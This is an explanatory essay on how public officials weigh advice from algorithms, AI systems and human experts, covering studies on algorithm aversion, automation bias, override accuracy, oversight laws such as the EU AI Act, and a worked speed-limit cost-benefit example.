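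### Rejecting an algorithm after seeing it err

Meehl noticed in the 1950s that experts resisted formulas that outperformed them, but for decades the evidence was largely anecdotal. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing a formula make mistakes was one cause of this resistance.

In the first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted how real past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, another saw the model's errors, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

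During practice, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average and the participants' by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The same happened in a task about air travel, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Confidence in the model consistently fell after participants saw it make errors, while confidence in people fell in only one study after participants saw people make larger errors.

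Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. A minister who catches her AI advisor citing a law that doesn't exist may stop trusting its forecasts too, even if they are better than her department's.

### Preferring advice labelled as an algorithm's

Many readers took these results to mean that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite when people had not yet seen any errors. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

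weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A minister who starts at 30%, hears 70% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 50%.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Those who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, against 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The same pattern appeared for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and her co-authors called this pattern algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

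Participants valued the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. In a further experiment, participants who knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates moved only 34% of the way towards its answer, although they would have done better to adopt it.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it err, while those who had seen no results either preferred it or were about evenly split. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reran the air travel task without showing any results, 88% chose the model's judgment over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

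Whether people prefer AI advice also depends on the subject. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. A forecast of rental supply is similar, unlike a decision about one family's eviction. In another review, of 440 results on consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

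Professionals may be less open than the public to advice of any kind. Logg and her co-authors asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to forecast Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyberattack, and the date of Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or other people, and when it came from an algorithm their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But this is weak evidence that they should have given the advice more weight, because there were only three forecasts and the advice itself had a Brier score of 0.34 on them, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

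### Following a machine despite the warning signs

Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available signs that the advice is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A minister who relies on an invented statistic that her officials could have checked makes an error of commission. If she never considers a housing allowance because the advisor didn't mention one, she makes an error of omission. Experiments on policy advice could easily miss errors of omission, because they usually give people a fixed set of options.

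*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks like those in their own jobs. This is encouraging for officials who work in a field they know, but less so for those new to their field, such as a minister who has just moved from transport to housing.

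Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. Cadets learn about AI and military decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

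Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone relying on overrides, because an official already needs more skill to meet the override condition as the advisor improves, and she may become less alert at the same time.

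### Three experiments on Dutch citizens and civil servants

The most direct test of public decision-makers comes from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as school board members and choose which of three new teachers should lose her job. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had.

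The scores and written evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. If people defer to machines simply because they are machines, they would be expected to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often when an algorithm produced the score.

In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied that teacher's surname, showing some participants a typical Dutch name and others El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This tested for selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. The table shows how often participants followed the score. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

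| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the three studies found automation bias. Citizens followed algorithms and consultants about equally often, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed consultants. The researchers surveyed the civil servants in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over a discriminatory fraud-detection algorithm brought down the Dutch government. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small enough to be due to chance.

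In the second study, citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.08 on a two-sided one. Most of the difference came from participants who thought the score came from the consultants (6.2% against 12.9%). Among those who thought it came from the algorithm, the figures were 10.6% and 11.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that algorithms neither removed the bias nor made it worse, although the study was too small to make that comparison well.

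The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. The researchers think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also say the civil servants may have given the answers they thought looked best, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them.

These experiments can't show whether participants recognised bad advice, because the fictional teachers had no real future performance. Participants read that the scores were 95% accurate. If that held for these cases, only one score in twenty would be wrong. Participants rejected about nine in ten, so they would have rejected far more right scores than wrong ones, and overriding the scores would not have helped overall. But the written evaluations were a good reason to doubt a low score, and the 95% figure may not have applied where evaluations and scores conflicted.

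### Judges and social workers with risk scores

Evidence from real decisions comes from US courts, where many judges see a score estimating the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider such scores. According to Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, judges released more defendants at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override low scores for black defendants than similar scores for white defendants.

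Whether such overrides help is hard to tell, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addressed this problem by comparing judges who received similar cases but released different shares of defendants. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

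Random overrides reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so *h*/*f* is 1 and overriding lowers accuracy whenever the advisor is right more than half the time. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. A court could therefore gain from letting only some judges override, though it would first have to work out which ones.

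Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether a judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases when the judge saw it, and in about 30% when the judge did not. The score therefore changed few decisions, and it did not significantly improve their accuracy. But following the recommendation every time would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide. The two studies' results may differ because of the judges, the algorithms or the methods, and the difference is a reason not to assume that either judges or algorithms are usually right.

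Some overrides reflect officials' values rather than an attempt at accuracy. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores implied. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also think they are less to blame. Counting such overrides as errors would mistake a disagreement about values for a failure to predict.

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to wrong advice. Staff there use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect, and for a time some of the scores shown were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff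 could also see the family's records and hear what the caller said. The housing minister has no comparable file for checking whether 70% is too high.

### Language-model advice that contains errors

Chatbots justify their advice in fluent prose, which could make mistakes easier to find or harder to suspect. To test this, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan in which they gave 44 doctors suggestions from ChatGPT on six cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the doctors, they planted mistakes in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only correct suggestions.

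All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training did not fully protect them. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from not having correct advice in three cases rather than from believing the mistakes.

The closest trial with public officials relied on errors the AI made on its own, not planted ones. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, some of whom used tools built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On questions about insurers' financial reports, staff with AI scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes instead of 50. They did worse on questions that required combining information from across a long document.

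On a data analysis task, staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, while staff without it scored 36.5, and AI saved no significant amount of time. This suggests that many staff with AI accepted wrong figures they could have checked, although the group without AI had ready-made spreadsheet tables that may have made the task easy. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors. The trial still shows how an AI tool can help officials with one part of a job and set them back on the next without their knowing where it helped.

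### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of gains.

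In the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at recognising a bad answer to it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so there are now more decisions where the AI is more accurate and working together would be expected to do worse than the AI alone.

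A study of breast cancer screening provides the numbers needed for the override condition. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. In the table, *f* is the share of correct ratings that the radiologists changed to wrong ones, and *h* is the share of wrong ratings that they corrected.

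| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | *h*/*f* | Overrides help if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 1.0 | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 2.6 | 72% |

More experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of the AI's wrong ratings that less experienced ones did, but both changed about the same share of its right ratings to wrong ones. If the AI were right 90% of the time, even the very experienced group would be right only 79% of the time. Radiologists see thousands of similar images and often learn the diagnosis later. Officials advising on rent caps get far less practice and feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to be better at telling good AI advice from bad, unless they have information the AI lacks.

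### Remedies

A remedy improves an official's overrides only if it raises *h*/*f*, the share of wrong answers she overrides divided by the share of right answers she overrides. Many remedies make people trust all advice more or all advice less. Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time, and an official overrides 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If a warning about AI errors raises these shares to 60% and 20%, she catches more mistakes, but her accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

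*Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased reliance on wrong AI advice, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was much easier than working it out. An explanation should therefore help an official who can look up a cited law or redo a sum. It is less likely to help with a forecast that the supply of rental housing will fall, because a story about landlords selling up can sound plausible whether or not supply falls.

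Explanations also do little to overcome people's aversion to algorithms. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a model. Seeing graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day did not make people significantly more willing to rely on it, but being allowed to adjust its predictions did. Only 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions. Some people can therefore improve on a model they are free to correct, although each participant made only 20 predictions, so some of the 68 may have been lucky.

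**Stated confidence.** In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a first-person phrase of doubt, people agreed with it less often and were more accurate. In an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), showing people a model's numerical confidence led them to rely on it more selectively but did not make their decisions more accurate, apparently because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. So a minister who knows that her AI advisor is unsure still needs a better source.

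An AI advisor could decline to answer when its advice is likely to be poor. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because it spared them the effort of comparing every recommendation with their own view. It tended to make people who felt less expert accept less advice.

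When the AI never abstained, the self-described experts accepted less and less of its advice as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound and nobody learned how any decision turned out. Senior officials may lose patience with a good advisor in the same way. But because Wolczynski and colleagues used only sound advice and made the AI abstain at random, their experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch mistakes.

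In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people followed less wrong advice when they had to think first, for example by making their own decision before seeing the AI's. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to a view first therefore seems to protect against bad advice partly by making people less willing to change their minds.

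Answering first also creates a record of what officials thought before they saw the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a standard measure of automation bias, which is how often people drop a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one from a machine. A department that stored its officials' first forecasts could calculate this rate once outcomes were known, and could also count how often officials had kept a wrong forecast after seeing a better one from the AI.

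The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of a system and encouraging slow, deliberate thinking. It also notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. A remedy that works for people reading X-rays may therefore not work for officials reading policy briefs.

### Rules that require human oversight

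Many laws rely on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and some require that the official's involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can catch the algorithm's mistakes, when mostly they can't. He thinks the policies also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty systems and lets agencies and suppliers blame the overseeing official for the mistakes.

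Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. Under this rule, a minister's power to reject AI advice would not count as a safeguard until someone had tested whether ministers reject it when they should.

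Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

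The Act therefore goes further than the policies Green criticised, because it treats oversight as something a system's design can help or hinder. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require evidence that overseers catch errors, and the doctors in Pakistan show that people can know about AI's mistakes and still follow them. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out general policy advice, so it covers systems that help decide who receives public benefits but not a chatbot that advises a minister on rents.

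Green may be too pessimistic about officials. Staff in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores, and automation bias looks weaker among specialists doing their own work. His proposal allows for this, because an agency with such staff would have the evidence he asks for.

A stronger reply is that an imperfect check may still be better than current practice. In Vaccaro's review, people with AI usually did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, but clearly better than people alone. An agency that postponed a useful system until it could prove its oversight worked would keep making its current errors in the meantime. This is a good reason to compare a proposed system with the existing process as well as with an ideal one, but it doesn't show that the official's power to override the system makes it safe.

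The legal scholar Johann Laux defends human oversight, but argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should assume overseers will sometimes fail and check them through measures such as collective decisions and limited terms. A department could apply this to its AI advisor by having a second team review a sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations. Reviewing only the overrides would reveal aversion to AI advice but miss automation bias, because officials don't override recommendations whose errors they fail to notice.

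## How officials use advice from human experts

A housing minister who ignored her AI advisor would still rely on civil servants, economists and lobbyists. They also make mistakes, and ministers sometimes ignore their good advice. A fair assessment of AI advice would therefore compare it with the human advice officials get now and how they use it.

### What officials learn from research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then exchange tickets for a lottery, with a trip to the United States as the prize, for the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they valued large studies more than small ones. Those who saw a result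 moved their estimates towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% attended. One to two years later, 32% of towns in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised a town's chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. The invitation raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

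Hjort and his co-authors can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were deferring to the people who ran the session rather than weighing the evidence.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well people interpret research. Their 400 participants were policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, whom they recruited through two development banks. Participants gave probabilities for the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw the results of hypothetical studies, and then gave their probabilities again. The standard rule for such a revision is:

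new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + study's variance)

Variance measures uncertainty and is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the minister expects a rent cap to cut supply by 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study finds a cut of 8%. If the standard deviation of the study's estimate is also 2 points, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5 and she should move her estimate to 6%. If it is 4 points, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2 and she should move only to 4.8%.

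Participants paid too little attention to this difference, and they changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies and to make their range of likely effects 31% too narrow. The biases were similar in all three groups, though only about 80 participants were policymakers. But policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

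People took uncertainty into account more when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals. An AI advisor might therefore convey uncertainty better by telling a minister, for example, that its forecast is based on four cities than by giving a range.

Officials may also overlook how a study was done. *All a-board* (2023) describes research on more than 2,000 US education officials, who preferred large studies from several places and from settings like their own, but showed no preference for experiments. A minister with the same preferences might trust a survey of many cities with rent caps more than a smaller study that isolated the effect of the cap.

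### Evidence that conflicts with an official's politics

The Brazilian officials showed little sign of discounting results they disliked, but early childhood programmes are probably less divisive than rent caps. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose the question of whether private firms should provide public services, which does divide Danish politicians.

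In one experiment, 954 local councillors compared made-up figures for two suppliers and judged which had done better. In one table, the first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The second did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, although the first had more satisfied parents. When the labels were neutral, such as "School A" and "School B", about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84% to 98% were right if the correct answer suited their politics, but only 38% to 61% if it went most strongly against their politics. Danish citizens showed a similar bias.

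The researchers gave councillors one, three or five comparisons that all favoured the same supplier. They expected more evidence to reduce the bias. Instead the bias grew, although the increase was statistically clear only when the private supplier did better. The extra comparisons gave councillors more numbers to work through but did not widen the supplier's lead, so this is weak evidence that stronger proof backfires. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect sustained evidence to change politicians' views eventually. A later Danish study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce the bias more than the public did.

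An AI advisor could prevent some of these mistakes by calculating the percentages and stating which supplier did better. But a minister who campaigned for a rent cap could still look harder for faults in a forecast that housing supply will fall than in a forecast that it won't.

### Proven ideas that cities did not adopt

Officials can also accept evidence without acting on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. Each city had worked with behavioural scientists to test small changes to its letters or emails, for instance to get more people to pay their fines. The changes were cheap and the cities had helped design them, so adopting them should have been easy.

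The cities adopted 27% of the changes tested in the 73 trials, including 30% of those that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a moderate influence of the evidence on adoption.

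Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered far more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter, but kept the letter in only 6 of the 52 trials where it was new. The gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and behavioural scientists had predicted 11. DellaVigna and his co-authors blame organisational inertia, since an office can easily reword a letter it already sends, but someone has to organise a new one. They estimate that the cities gained only a third of the improvement that adopting every successful change would have brought.

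City staff said support from their leaders would help them most and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful remedies. A more accurate AI advisor would therefore do little for an office like theirs, but it could do more for the housing minister, because she can set the priorities herself.

### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

Some expert advice deserves little weight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing political forecasts by economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it. Statistical models were the most accurate. On average, the experts did slightly worse than a rule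 that always predicts more of the same, and only slightly better than random guessing.

The experts did have some skill. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they easily beat a group of undergraduates. But they did no better in their own field than outside it, and they were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

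The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their politics, qualifications or access to secret information did. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs and the other foxes. Hedgehogs explained most things with one big idea and often described events as certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, looked for objections to their own views and were less sure of themselves. Foxes were more accurate. After a surprise, they changed their probability estimates by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%.

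When Tetlock used many detailed scenarios to ask whether Canada would break up, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1, and the exercise made their forecasts as poor as the hedgehogs'. A minister who keeps asking her advisors for more scenarios may therefore get worse forecasts from the best of them.

The test put the experts at a disadvantage. They worked alone, had little at stake and probably answered many questions quickly. The economist Bryan Caplan also objects that the questions left out absurd options, which experts would have ruled out and random guesses would not. More recent work suggests that specialist knowledge helps with some long-range questions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts covering up to 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists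 on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

Tetlock thinks political experts are very good at asking questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A minister could use them for that and take her short-range forecasts from the forecaster with the best record, which may now be an AI system. She should be wary of judging an AI system by its style, though. A chatbot can express doubts and qualifications on request, so they are a weaker sign of accuracy than they were in Tetlock's experts.

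### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A minister who can't judge an economic argument may still be able to judge which economists to trust. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's guide for policymakers, *Expertise and public policy*, recommends asking about much the same things. Some of this evidence is much less useful when the expert is an AI system.

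**Arguments.** Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggests that they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but he warns that quick, smooth answers may show only skill at debating. This warning applies more strongly to chatbots, which answer nearly everything quickly and smoothly and can argue either side of the rent-cap question. The minister can still have someone check the studies a chatbot cites.

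A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Even a thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence that he is right, however reliable he is.

Suppose two AI models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. What their agreement is worth depends on how many mistakes they share.

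| Second model | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the first | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Shares 12 of the first model's 20 mistakes | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

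The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

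N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

A second model is more useful as a warning than as confirmation. In the table's middle row, the models disagree on 16 questions, and the first is right on only 8 of them. The minister's confidence in the first model's answer should fall from 80% to 50% if the second disagrees, but rise only to 86% if it agrees.

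**Credentials.** Goldman treats degrees and professional qualifications as a form of agreement, because established experts award them. Even among people, they are a poor guide to forecasting ability. Gardner and Tetlock report that forecasters with a doctorate or a professorship are barely more accurate than those without. The AI equivalent is a high exam score, which is even weaker evidence of expertise. A person who passes an economics exam has usually learned other things too, such as when to ask for help, but an AI system may pass without having learned them.

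Advisers' interests can bias their advice. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, but the company that trains it does, so a minister should be warier of its advice on AI regulation than on rents. She should also find out who wrote the system's instructions, since her own department could have told it to favour government policy.

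Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. People who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. The minister can likewise check a supply forecast against what happened.

Track records are at least as useful for judging AI as for judging people. A department can test one model on thousands of questions, while few economists have a scored record for a minister to consult. Goldman also thinks it is reasonable to trust people trained by proven experts, but that inference is riskier with AI. A company's new model may fail where its old one succeeded, so the new model needs its own track record.

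### Rules that make expert advice safer to follow

Ministers rarely have to judge experts without help. Many governments publish expert advice, make advisors declare their interests, consult people who disagree, and leave the decision to ministers. These rules help other people notice bad advice and bad reasons for rejecting good advice, though they don't make the experts more accurate.

When expert advice is published, people can see when officials override it. In 2008, Britain's official advisors on drugs recommended against moving cannabis into a stricter legal category, but the government moved it anyway. Because the advice was public, anyone could compare it with the government's reasons. The government later dismissed the advisors' chair, David Nutt, after he criticised its policy, so publication can also harm the advisor.

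An AI system has no job to lose, and its advice is easy to publish. But a committee usually gives one answer, while a minister can ask a chatbot the same question ten times and publish the answer she likes best. A department that extended a rule about publishing committee advice to chatbots would have to publish every version of the question and every answer.

Declarations of interest are also easy to adapt for AI advisors. The supplier could declare its commercial stake in the policy, and the department could publish the instructions it gave the system.

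The practice of consulting rival advisors is harder to reproduce with AI. US law requires the members of federal advisory committees to represent a balance of views, but three chatbots from three companies could make most of the same mistakes. The minister would get more independent advice by consulting an AI system along with people who have different evidence, such as landlords, tenants' groups and local officials.

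Rival advisors are more useful when someone checks their forecasts against what happens. Gardner and Tetlock propose that the two sides of a policy debate state in advance what they expect to happen and what would prove them wrong. The department and the AI advisor could do this before the minister decides on the cap. If she imposes it, the fall in supply would show whose forecast was closer, although one case would be weak evidence of which of them is generally better.

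The rule that advisors advise and ministers decide is the easiest to copy on paper, but it has not kept advisors from having power. In 1989 Nigel Lawson resigned as Britain's finance minister after Margaret Thatcher refused to dismiss Alan Walters, an economic advisor who disagreed with him and had no formal authority over policy. Ministers can also follow the rule while approving almost everything their advisors recommend. Chairs of the US humanities agency accepted over 90% of expert recommendations, according to testimony. That could mean the experts were usually right or that nobody looked closely.

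## Whether advice on contested policy can be neutral

A policy recommendation cannot be neutral because it has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, though a forecast of a clearly defined event can come close. Much policy advice falls in between, since it reads as fact but depends on a judgment about what matters. Leaving the final decision to a minister is a weak safeguard if her advisor's paper already contains the value judgments that the decision depends on.

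### A speed limit that depends on the price of an hour

Suppose a transport minister asks her AI advisor whether to lower the speed limit on a 40-kilometre road from 100 to 80 kilometres an hour. Drivers make 4 million trips a year along the whole road. If they drive at the limit, the change would lengthen each trip from 24 minutes to 30, adding 400,000 hours of travel a year. The advisor estimates that the lower limit would prevent two deaths a year.

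To compare hours with deaths, the advisor needs a price for each. Economists usually estimate the value of preventing a death from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. The calculation is then:

yearly net benefit = 2 × value of preventing a death − 400,000 × value of an hour

| Value of an hour | Value of preventing a death | Yearly net benefit | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
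| €10 | €3 million | +€2 million | Lower the limit |
| €20 | €3 million | −€2 million | Keep the limit |
| €10 | €5 million | +€6 million | Lower the limit |
| €20 | €5 million | +€2 million | Lower the limit |

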